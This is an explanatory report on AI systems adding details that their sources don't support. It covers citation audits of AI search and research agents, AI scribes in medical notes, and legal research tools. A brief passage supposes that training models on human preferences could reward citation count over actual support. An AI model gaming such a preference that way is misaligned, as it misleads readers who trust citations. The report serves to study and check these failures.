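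| P-204 tripped at 02:10 on 3 March. | Note | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The pump that tripped that night is a centrifugal model. | Note, register | Yes, by the two together | 2 of 2 |
| Overheating caused the trip. | Guide | No | 0 of 1 |
| The operator restarted it at 02:25 in line with site procedure. | Note, procedure | No | 0 of 2 |
| Nobody was injured. | None | No | None to count |

Citation recall is 2 out of 5 (40%), and citation precision is 3 out of 6 (50%). The note confirms the restart time in the fourth sentence, and the procedure exists, but neither document shows that the operator followed the procedure.

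The last sentence is in the note and fails only because it has no citation. Adding one would raise recall to 60% and precision to 57% without changing the answer's wording. A sentence that has good evidence but no citation therefore lowers recall as much as one that states a cause nobody recorded.

### Early tests of cited answers

In February and March 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote their own answers. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained annotators judged the answers and rated how useful they seemed, from 1 to 5.

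| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Average recall was 51.5% and average precision 74.5%. YouChat pulls the first figure down a long way, and the other three engines averaged 65%.

Of the four engines, Bing Chat had the most accurate citations but the lowest rating for usefulness, and the engine with the least accurate citations had the highest. Four engines are too few to establish a rule, but the paper's explanation is plausible. Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased its sources, which makes a citation accurate even when the copied sentence doesn't answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological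 evolution.

The same year, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a test that automates these measurements. It uses 1,000 questions from each of three collections and an entailment classifier to check whether the cited passages support each sentence. The classifier's recall judgements matched people's 85.1% of the time. According to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, nine later studies reused ALCE as a benchmark.

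ALCE allows a direct comparison between retrieving sources before answering and finding them afterwards. The table shows results for the ChatGPT model of the time on ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5, a collection of open questions from an internet forum. "Correct" is the share of the expected facts that the answers contained.

| Method | ASQA: correct | ASQA: citation recall | ELI5: correct | ELI5: citation recall |
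|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read five passages, then write | 40.4% | 73.6% | 12.0% | 51.1% |
| Search while writing | 32.4% | 58.3% | 13.4% | 45.6% |
| Answer from memory, then find sources | 38.3% | 26.7% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

On ELI5, the answers written from memory contained more of the expected facts than the other answers, but had by far the worst citations. Gao and colleagues looked at examples and found that the model often wrote correct statements that didn't resemble any retrieved passage, so the later search found no good passage to cite. Irrelevant passages also distracted the models that read passages before answering.

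An answer can have a good citation score without being useful. When Gao and colleagues submitted the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer, citing that result, the citation scores were almost perfect but the answer covered few of the expected facts.

All these systems are obsolete. Later audits mostly examine *research agents*, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. The agents' failures are easier to understand by type than as one overall rate.

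### References that do not exist

Invented references have appeared in court filings and consultancy reports, and search tools have not eliminated them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten models and agents. Between 5% and 18% did not open. The researchers looked these up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed addresses with an archived copy as stale, meaning that a real page had since disappeared, and the rest as hallucinated.

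By this test, 3–13% of all cited addresses had probably never existed. OpenAI's research agent had a rate of 3.5%, and most of its dead links were stale. The agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 13.3%. Rao and colleagues call their estimates conservative, but a real page that the archive never saved would also count as hallucinated, so some rates could be too high.

Dead links are the easiest failure to fix, because a program can test a link without understanding the text. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own citations. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify about a fifth of either model's final links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing addresses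 that the tool had already flagged.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, a method for testing this in medicine. A language model writes questions from medical texts. The models under test answer in two or three sentences and have to give a web address for every medical fact. One of them, a version of GPT-4, searches Bing first. SourceCheckup then splits the answers into separate medical facts and compares each one with the cited pages. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that valid links in this study did not ensure that the sources fully supported the answers, even for models that searched first.

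Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the accountancy firm PwC separate the two problems more clearly in *Cited but Not Verified*. They had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. For each claim and the page cited for it, they tested whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. A model judged the last two.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
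|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the headline will nearly always be reassured, including many times when the page doesn't support the claim.

The last column probably makes the models look worse than they are. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain. It also checked one page at a time, so both citations for the centrifugal pump in the example would fail, although together they support the sentence. And if a passage had a single citation at the end, the audit applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even though the citation may have been for only the last one.

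The same audit found that more searching made the citations less accurate. The share of GPT-5.4's citations that passed the fact check fell from 78.6% with a limit of two tool calls to 45.9% with a limit of 10 and 16.7% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. Onweller and colleagues think that models mix up facts when they combine many sources. Longer passages with one citation at the end could also have contributed, given how the audit assigned citations.

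In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked whether any source the system listed supported a statement, even if the citation didn't point to that source. For someone looking for additions, this matters more than whether the citation points to the right source. They put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025. Among the research agents, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's to 97.5% for Perplexity's.

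The low figure is more believable than the high one. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements. The model judge considered about seven of them relevant to the question, and almost none of those had support. Yet the reports averaged about six citations, 58% of which supposedly supported their statements. If both results were right, nearly all the accurate citations would have to be attached to irrelevant statements. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in the text and 50.3% in a table. The model judge agreed only moderately with people about whether a source supported a statement (a correlation of 0.62).

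One reason for bad citations is that models sometimes cite pages they haven't opened, relying on the short extracts in search results. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave models the same search results and found that the share of questions they answered without opening any page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%, depending on the model. When models relied on extracts alone, 6.4% of their citations were "unfaithful", compared with 2.3% when they cited a page they had opened. The models chose when to open a page, so easier questions may explain part of the gap. Both rates are far lower than those in the audits of long reports.

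### Details that ride along

An unsupported addition is hardest to spot when the citation supports the rest of the sentence, because a reader who opens the source finds the right subject and most of the right facts.

*ReportBench* (2025) describes a report by OpenAI's research agent that cited a real paper on training models to write database queries. The report described the paper's method accurately but named "Kulkarni" among the authors. Nobody of that name worked on the paper. A Kulkarni had published on the same subject elsewhere, and the researchers suspect the model remembered the name from training. This is the same kind of addition as Mr Juncker's first name, except that this one was wrong and had a citation next to it.

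Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors through three open-source research systems. In each system, some agents search and summarise, others write notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. The researchers worked backwards from a faulty sentence in the report to find the agent whose output first departed from its own input. They also separated hallucinations, which the agent's input didn't support, from errors in the citations alone.

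The last column below multiplies the share of sentences that fail on recall by the share of errors that were hallucinations. It is a rough estimate because one sentence can contain more than one error.

| System | Citation recall | Hallucinations, as a share of errors | Sentences with unsupported content (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

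MS-Agent's citation recall is half of AI-Q's, but its reports probably don't contain more unsupported content. They sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages, which makes their claims hard to check but not necessarily false. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to real sources that didn't contain them.

The systems made the fewest mistakes when an agent handled one document at a time. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts from single pages had faults, compared with 70.8% of sampled sentences in the notes that combined several pages. A weaker model wrote those notes, so the number of documents may not be the only cause.

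Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One instructed the orchestrator not to use information without citations, and the other replaced the notes with the original extracts. Each raised citation recall by about five points, from 64.5% to just under 70%, with no loss of quality. The standard errors are around four points, so the true gain could be much smaller. Precision rose from 87.6% to 91.0% with the instruction and 94.1% with the extracts. The instruction is easy to add, but about three in ten sentences would probably still fail the recall test.

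### Sources found after the answer

A cited document can support a statement without having played any part in producing it. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with the question of Germany's capital, which a model can answer from its training. Given a document that says the capital is Berlin, the model may take the answer from the document, or it may answer from training and cite the document because it matches, and the reader sees the same sentence and link either way.

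They call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement. They call it *faithful* only if the model also received the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. This is stricter than ordinary faithfulness because it also concerns how the model produced the statement. They call answering first and citing afterwards *post-rationalisation*.

To look for it, they tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations, in three steps:

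1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited them. A cited phrase might be just "Emperor Penguin".
2. The researchers added that phrase, without any context, to the end of another document.
3. They asked the question again with the altered document included, and noted whether the model now cited it for the same phrase.

A stray "Emperor Penguin" in a document is not evidence about which penguin is largest, so a model that cites the document for that claim is probably matching words. The model repeated the original phrase in 63–70% of cases. When it did, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

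This is good evidence that the model often chose citations by shallow matching. It is weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, because the model could have read the answer in a proper source and then also cited the altered document. The abstract says that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness, but that figure comes from testing the model's response to a planted phrase under the least favourable condition, so it doesn't measure the faithfulness of the model's ordinary citations. The study also tested only a compressed version of one model.

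A correct citation is enough for a reader who only needs support for a claim. If the register lists P-204 as centrifugal, the manager can keep the word "centrifugal" whether the model read the register before or after writing it. Wallat and colleagues argue that in law and medicine a reader may struggle to judge whether a complex document supports a statement, and needs to know that the model used the document. That is a fair point, but the reader can't observe whether it did.

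The distinction matters more to whoever chooses or maintains the system, because a model that answers from memory will go on writing "centrifugal" after someone replaces the pump and updates the register. A team can test for this by changing the pump type in a copy of the register and asking again. If the answer stays the same and still cites the register, the model did not get the pump type from the source it cited.

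Searching for sources after writing a claim also favours sources that agree with it. A search for evidence that overheating trips pumps returns pages that support the claim, and the reader never sees the pages on electrical faults that a search for "why do pumps trip" would have returned.

### Whether readers open citations

Most readers don't check citations. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of people using Google and found that when a results page included an AI Overview, Google's automatic summary, only 1% of visits led to a click on a source cited in it. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found the most checking on ChatGPT, where people hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. For scientists using AI research tools, *Understanding Usage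 and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports average click rates of 5.5% for reports that a model judged to be of high quality and 3.8% for poor ones.

Better source displays may help a little. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several layouts and found that they changed how people explored the sources, but clicks through to the full text stayed below one per round in every layout.

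People may check a chatbot's claims even when they rarely click its citations. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could visit any website while using a chatbot, and the chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary websites they visited. Some people evidently prefer to look things up for themselves, which they can do only for public facts.

Citations also raise trust when they are unrelated to the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated their trust in each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations came from a search on the answer's text, and for others they came from earlier participants' unrelated questions.

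Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The researchers report that random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants checked only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, and checking meant hovering the mouse over a citation to see its web address. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 out of 10, against 7.73). Seeing the address was apparently enough to reveal that a source was unrelated, but it wouldn't reveal that a maintenance guide doesn't support a claim about what caused a particular trip.

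*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered experiment on a sample representative of the US population, also found that links and citations increased trust even when they were incorrect or hallucinated. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's choices between pairs of answers and found that preference rose about as much with the number of irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) as with the number of supporting ones (0.29). Training models on such choices could reward the number of citations rather than their support, though the study didn't test this.

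### A routine for checking a cited text

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. The steps below take these questions in the order a reader would work through them. A reader short of time can start with the statements that a decision depends on.

1. **Mark the sentences without a citation.** Look for each one in the sources already listed. If it is there, add the citation. If not, treat the sentence as an addition.
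2. **Open every link.** If one fails, search for the title and try a web archive before concluding that the source is invented.
3. **Find the supporting words.** Copy them next to the claim, as in any claim-by-claim check. A page on the right topic is not enough.
4. **Check what is left of the sentence.** Cross out everything the copied words support. Leftovers such as "because of overheating", an extra author or "in line with site procedure" need their own source or have to go.
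5. **Ask whether the source could know.** Only a record or a witness from that night can say why P-204 tripped.

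## Additions in medical records

The clinician who signs a medical note is usually the best witness to the consultation, but may no longer be the one who writes the note. An *ambient scribe* is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the clinician to review. Other tools summarise a patient's existing records, for example when the patient leaves hospital. Both kinds of tool do source-based tasks, and both add details that are not in their sources.

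### From recording to signature

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI scribe sold by Suki works. The software fetches some information about the patient and the visit from the health record and transcribes the conversation. Language models then turn the information and transcript into a structured note, which the clinician edits and signs. Each step can introduce additions or leave earlier ones in place.

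An audio recording of a consultation misses anything that isn't said aloud. If a doctor listens to a patient's chest in silence, the recording contains no finding, so a line such as "chest clear" in the note has no source, even if it is true. Poor sound also leaves gaps. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 mock consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the question about allergies, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

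Speech recognition can mishear words or invent them. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues reported invented speech in transcripts by Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, warns that transcription errors may affect underrepresented groups of speakers most. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the patients' organisation Healthwatch England found AI scribes making these errors. One of Fox and colleagues' notes replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. That looks like a mishearing, but an error in drafting the note from a correct transcript could have produced the same result.

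**Draft.** Transcription only has to be faithful to what people said, but drafting takes judgement about what is relevant, as the review *For the record* points out. Typical additions at this step include:

- **An examination that nobody performed.** Two of the three scribes wrote examination findings for telephone consultations. In one call the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point and couldn't. The note described the rash under "physical examination".
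- **A diagnosis inferred from a drug.** A patient mentions taking metformin, and the note lists type 2 diabetes. That is usually right, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome.
- **A reason for a decision.** A doctor prescribes an antibiotic without explaining why, and the note supplies "for suspected bacterial infection". This is circumstantial inference, like the pump's overheating.
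- **A plan recorded as done.** One consultation ended with a heart tracing (ECG) still to be booked, and the note said that the clinic had performed it that day.

If the clinician does not delete an addition before signing the record, later readers will take it as the clinician's own statement. Gefen (August 2026) reported in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* that a patient had found a claim of drug use in a medical letter, though she had never taken the drug. Nobody keeps a record of the drugs a person has not taken, so her own word was her only evidence against the letter.

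### What the published rates count

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. The lowest figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues instead asked 31 physicians in California to rate AI-drafted notes from their own visits.

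| Study | Notes checked | What counts | Rate | Are false additions separated from unsettled ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450, by GPT-4, from mock consultations | Sentences without evidence in the transcript | 1.47% of sentences | No |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356, from real visits | Inaccurate content that nobody discussed | 11.5% of notes | Yes, as far as the physician remembers |
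| Palm and colleagues | 97, from real visits | Inaccuracies that reviewers blamed on hallucination | 31% of notes | Partly, because reviewers weren't at the visit |
| Fox and colleagues | 565, from mock consultations | Any verified error, including omissions | 31.3% of notes | No |

The rates in the first and last rows differ by a factor of about twenty, mostly because one is per sentence and the other is per note. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence had the same independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that share, but the notes with the 1.47% rate could still be little better than those with the one-in-three rate.

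Only Taylor and colleagues come close to counting false additions alone. They asked physicians about content that was both inaccurate and undiscussed, so a true detail that nobody had mentioned shouldn't count. The physicians answered from memory, typically about four hours after the visit.

Asgari and colleagues counted 191 hallucinated sentences. Of these, 56 were negations, which contradicted the consultation. The other 135 included both false additions and additions that nobody could confirm or refute from a transcript.

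Fox and colleagues' total also combines false additions with ones that may be true. A note that records an examination during a telephone call is false, because the examination couldn't have happened. But several notes called a patient female when nobody had mentioned the patient's sex, and those notes may have been correct. The scribes in this test had no patient records, which many clinics would supply. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%.

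The studies that graded severity used different scales. In Asgari and colleagues' study, doctors rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they could change diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 17% of the omissions, which were more common. In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians used a scale from 0 to 5 and gave 9 of the 41 hallucinations a 4 or 5, for potentially serious harm. The nine notes containing them were 2.5% of all the notes rated. Advice on substance abuse that the doctor hadn't given scored 0, while wrongly stating that a patient had diabetes scored 4.

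Clinicians' complaints can show which errors they notice, but not how common those errors are. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), reports of wrong drug names, doses and instructions made up 18.5% of the safety-related feedback that clinicians submitted. Another 15.4% concerned the history or the assessment and plan, including conditions that the patient didn't have.

### How the standard changes the count

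Fox and colleagues used language models to find possible errors, then told two more model reviewers to reject any they defensibly could. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 survived. A physician among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 surviving candidates, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the two also judged all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in to be genuine errors. Either the strict procedure discards many real errors or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags, and the study doesn't establish which.

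The researchers then gave one of the reviewing models a more lenient instruction, asking it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. On the same 115 notes, the share with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Neither figure is the true rate. (Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools, though they didn't use its products in the study.)

Allowing reasonable medical inference in notes lowers the count of hallucinations. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) tested notes from 100 consultations for Augnito, which makes clinical documentation software. A model judge that required every claim to be explicit in the transcript flagged 35.2% as hallucinated. A second judge, which accepted reasonable medical inference, flagged 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators flagged. The second judge also had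 a medical knowledge base and could look for evidence in every section of the note, so accepting inference doesn't explain the whole drop.

Some of the claims that the strict judge rejected were clearly acceptable, such as "metformin" for a patient who takes Glucophage, a brand of the same drug. Others are harder to defend. If a patient describes burning stomach pain and takes antacids, the second judge accepts "likely peptic ulcer disease" even if the doctor never mentioned an ulcer. The inference may be medically sound, but the assessment section of a note records what the doctor concluded, so an ulcer that the doctor never considered is a false entry even if the patient turns out to have one. The second judge also accepts "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs were normal, although a person can be in severe pain with a normal pulse.

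### Summaries of hospital records

A tool that summarises a hospital record has far more to read than a scribe, and the record may itself contain old mistakes. In August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues released a preprint on a summary tool inside Epic, a hospital record system, at a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 small claims, and that an automatic detector flagged 11.79% of them.

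The 12% is a share of claims, not of summaries, so with about 60 claims in each summary, there were roughly seven flags per summary. The detector agreed with physicians on 97% of claims in a validation test, but the test covered only five summaries. Yesil Science calls the flagged claims fabricated without saying how the study defined a hallucination, so readers can't tell how many were false and how many were unsettled. On average the tool drew on only 5.8% of a patient's available notes, and a claim missing from those notes might still be somewhere in the other 94%.

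When the researchers generated summaries again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. A doctor who has checked one summary can't assume the next version will contain the same additions.

Earlier studies disagree widely on how common errors are in hospital summaries. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Errors averaged only 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, though three scored 4 or more. Stanford (2026) describes errors as rare in a hospital pilot of a discharge-summary tool that its own researchers built. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), the main concern in the pilot was missing details. The two studies used different tools and different kinds of readers. Researchers who score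 errors for a study look for them, whereas busy physicians report the ones that interfere with their work. The pilot's detailed safety feedback also covers only 100 summaries, from 384 discharges.

### Why a true detail can still mislead

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a cough on Monday, and the scribe adds "chest clear". On Thursday a second doctor hears crackling in the patient's lungs. Monday's note makes this look like a new development, which may change the treatment. If nobody listened on Monday, there is nothing to compare Thursday's finding with. The chest may well have been clear on Monday, but the second doctor relies on the note as evidence that somebody checked.

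Fox and colleagues cite research from 2010 in which 54–78% of the text in hospital notes duplicated earlier notes. A model's addition can be copied from note to note in the same way. Once it appears in three notes, they seem to confirm one another, although all three repeat a single sentence that the model wrote.

Other people rely on the record for other purposes. An insurer may pay for an ECG because the note lists it as performed. A court or a complaints panel may read "discussed the risks of aspirin" as evidence that the doctor warned the patient. Fox and colleagues found a similar note from a visit in which the clinician had only asked whether an *earlier* doctor had discussed those risks. These readers need to know what happened during the visit, and they can't tell that from whether a sentence is medically plausible.

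The clinician is often the only person who can confirm whether an added detail is true, and only for a short time. A doctor who examined twenty patients' chests on Monday may not remember a particular exam by Friday.

### Comparison with notes that people write

People also write things that their sources don't support. Palm and colleagues had specialists write notes from the same recordings that the scribe used, and blinded reviewers found hallucinations in 20% of the specialists' notes and 31% of the scribe's. The specialists hadn't attended the visits, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the treating doctors' own notes would have been. All the authors had links to the scribe's maker, and the recordings date from October 2024.

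The reviewers still preferred the scribe's notes overall, by 47% to 39%. They found them more thorough but less accurate and less succinct. An outpatient trial with 18 pairs of notes, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, found a similar trade-off. The scribe's notes scored higher than the clinicians' for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) but lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). A long, well-organised note can impress readers while containing more statements to check.

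*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared physicians' and models' narratives of 100 hospital admissions. Reviewers liked both equally. The models' narratives contained more errors overall, but the physicians' were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors, as Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports. One explanation in the study is that the physicians knew things that nobody had yet written down. For example, a doctor who adds that the patient's daughter will help at home may have spoken to her that morning, which a model can't have done, but a check against the notes counts the addition as an error in either case. The study also allows for the simpler explanation that doctors misremember.

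Ratings of overall quality don't establish whether scribe products or people write better notes. Fox and colleagues describe a study by Reddy and colleagues in which thirty blinded raters scored notes by eleven scribe products and eighteen people. The human notes scored better on every measure, the opposite of the result in the outpatient trial. Both studies used versions of the PDQI-9 rating scale. In an older study, two raters scored 220 emergency notes on that scale, and their scores barely correlated (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement).

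### What clinicians catch before signing

None of these audits measured how often clinicians remove additions before signing. Fox and colleagues call such a study the obvious next step. The closest evidence is the test by Biro and colleagues, in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

In a pilot at NYU Langone in New York, trainee doctors edited a smaller share of the text in AI-written summaries than in physician-written ones. Senior doctors who then reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the worry as a tendency to trust polished text and overlook its mistakes.

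Editing figures alone are hard to interpret. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited and typically changed 9% of the words. Such light editing may be reasonable, since they reported no problem in 68% of the notes they rated. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, so signed notes can have received very different amounts of review.

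Clinicians may also miss errors when their only task is checking. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's preprint in which clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while reviewing software flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The software may have flagged too much. In a related test, ten clinicians agreed only weakly about whether flagged errors were real, so human judgement isn't a reliable standard for either figure.

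Fox and colleagues suggest where a clinician with little time should look:

1. **Allergies and medicines.** Check that each allergy, drug and dose matches what someone said.
2. **Examination findings.** Delete any that the consultation could not have produced.
3. **Name and sex.** Check these if the health record didn't supply them.
4. **The diagnosis.** Make sure that the note contains the one you gave the patient.
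5. **Tests and prescriptions.** Check that the note doesn't record a proposal as something already done.

To address additions, the second item should also have the clinician delete, after an in-person visit, any normal finding for a part of the body they didn't examine.

Software can do some of this work. Fox and colleagues report that model judges were fairly good at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored only 0.50 to 0.63 on notes with missing content.

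Better prompts may reduce the number of additions. When Asgari and colleagues added style rules to one prompt and told the model to write "unknown" if the transcript lacked a detail, major hallucinations fell from four to one across 25 notes. But when the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote from the list, major hallucinations rose to 25. An extraction step therefore does not necessarily make notes safer, though the experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and tested only one way of extracting facts.

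### What the tools offer in return

The best-supported benefit is relief for clinicians. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports that in Lukac and colleagues' randomised trial of two AI scribes, some measures of burnout improved while the effect on documentation time was mixed. Both scribes continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies. The trial covered more than 48,000 visits with a scribe, but it measured errors by asking physicians rather than by auditing the notes.

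Stanford likewise reports less burnout among the physicians in its discharge-summary pilot. More than 65% of the clinicians thought the tool saved time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved more than 15 minutes per summary. TechTarget reports that the measured average saving was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. Only ten physicians answered the survey on burnout, and burnout worsened for two of them.

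Those 2.9 minutes leave little time for more checking. Rashkin and colleagues' experienced annotators needed 4.4 minutes to compare one short news summary with its article, and the notes from a hospital stay are far longer than one article. Some of the relief may come from physicians reading a fluent draft less closely than they would have read the record, but none of these studies tested that.

### Official guidance

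Regulators rely heavily on the signature. Fox and colleagues summarise the official positions as they stood in August 2026:

| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| Great Britain | The medicines regulator, the MHRA, says that a scribe is not a medical device if it summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. |
| England | NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, and to keep auditing their own notes. |
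| Australia | A scribe that only transcribes is not a medical device. One that generates a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician didn't state is. |
| United States | The Food and Drug Administration had published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and was collecting comments. |

Stanciuc counts 27 scribes in use in the NHS, none of them regulated as a medical device. The British position relies on clinicians to review the notes, but nobody has measured how well that review works. Participants in an MHRA workshop warned that clinicians may check less as a product proves reliable.

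The Australian rule comes closest to addressing additions directly. Under a literal reading, a scribe that wrote "type 2 diabetes" because a patient mentioned metformin would be a medical device. The rule covers an invented examination finding less clearly, since "chest clear" is neither a diagnosis nor a recommendation.

NHS England's requirement gives buyers a reason to ask for an error rate, but none of these bodies sets a standard for measuring one. A hospital that receives a figure from a supplier should ask for the unit, the instructions given to reviewers, and whether additions that nobody could confirm or rule out count as errors. Its own clinicians can then check a random sample of drafts by the same rules on the day of the visit, while they still remember which patients they examined.

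## Additions in law, consultancy, government and news

A doctor who doubts a line in a medical note can sometimes ask the patient, but a judge, a client or a newspaper reader usually has only the document and the sources it names. Writers in these fields therefore support their statements with cases, studies and quoted experts, and language models have invented all three. The most detailed evidence comes from court filings, because judges explain in writing what was wrong with them.

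### What a legal citation is for

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to show a court that the law already supports their argument. According to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a citation serves this purpose only if the cited authority supports the specific statement it is cited for, in that jurisdiction, on that date and at that stage of the case. A real decision can fail on any of these points. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches common mistakes with the checks that catch them.

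| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Looking up the citation in a database |
| The case exists but doesn't support the statement | Reading the case |
| A later court overturned the case | A citator, which tracks what later courts did with a decision |
| The argument gives away a point or drops a strong one | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Free Law Project, the nonprofit Hicks writes for, offers the first check for free. The others require careful reading, a paid subscription or knowledge of the client.

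### The Stanford test of research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Both sell AI tools that search their own collections before answering, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three of these tools. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on a particular court or period, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't later select the ones that made the tools look bad, and scored every answer by hand.

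They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without a citation counted as "incomplete". The peer-reviewed version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), gives the results below. The last column is calculated from those results, leaving out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
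|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Just over one in six | Nearly half |

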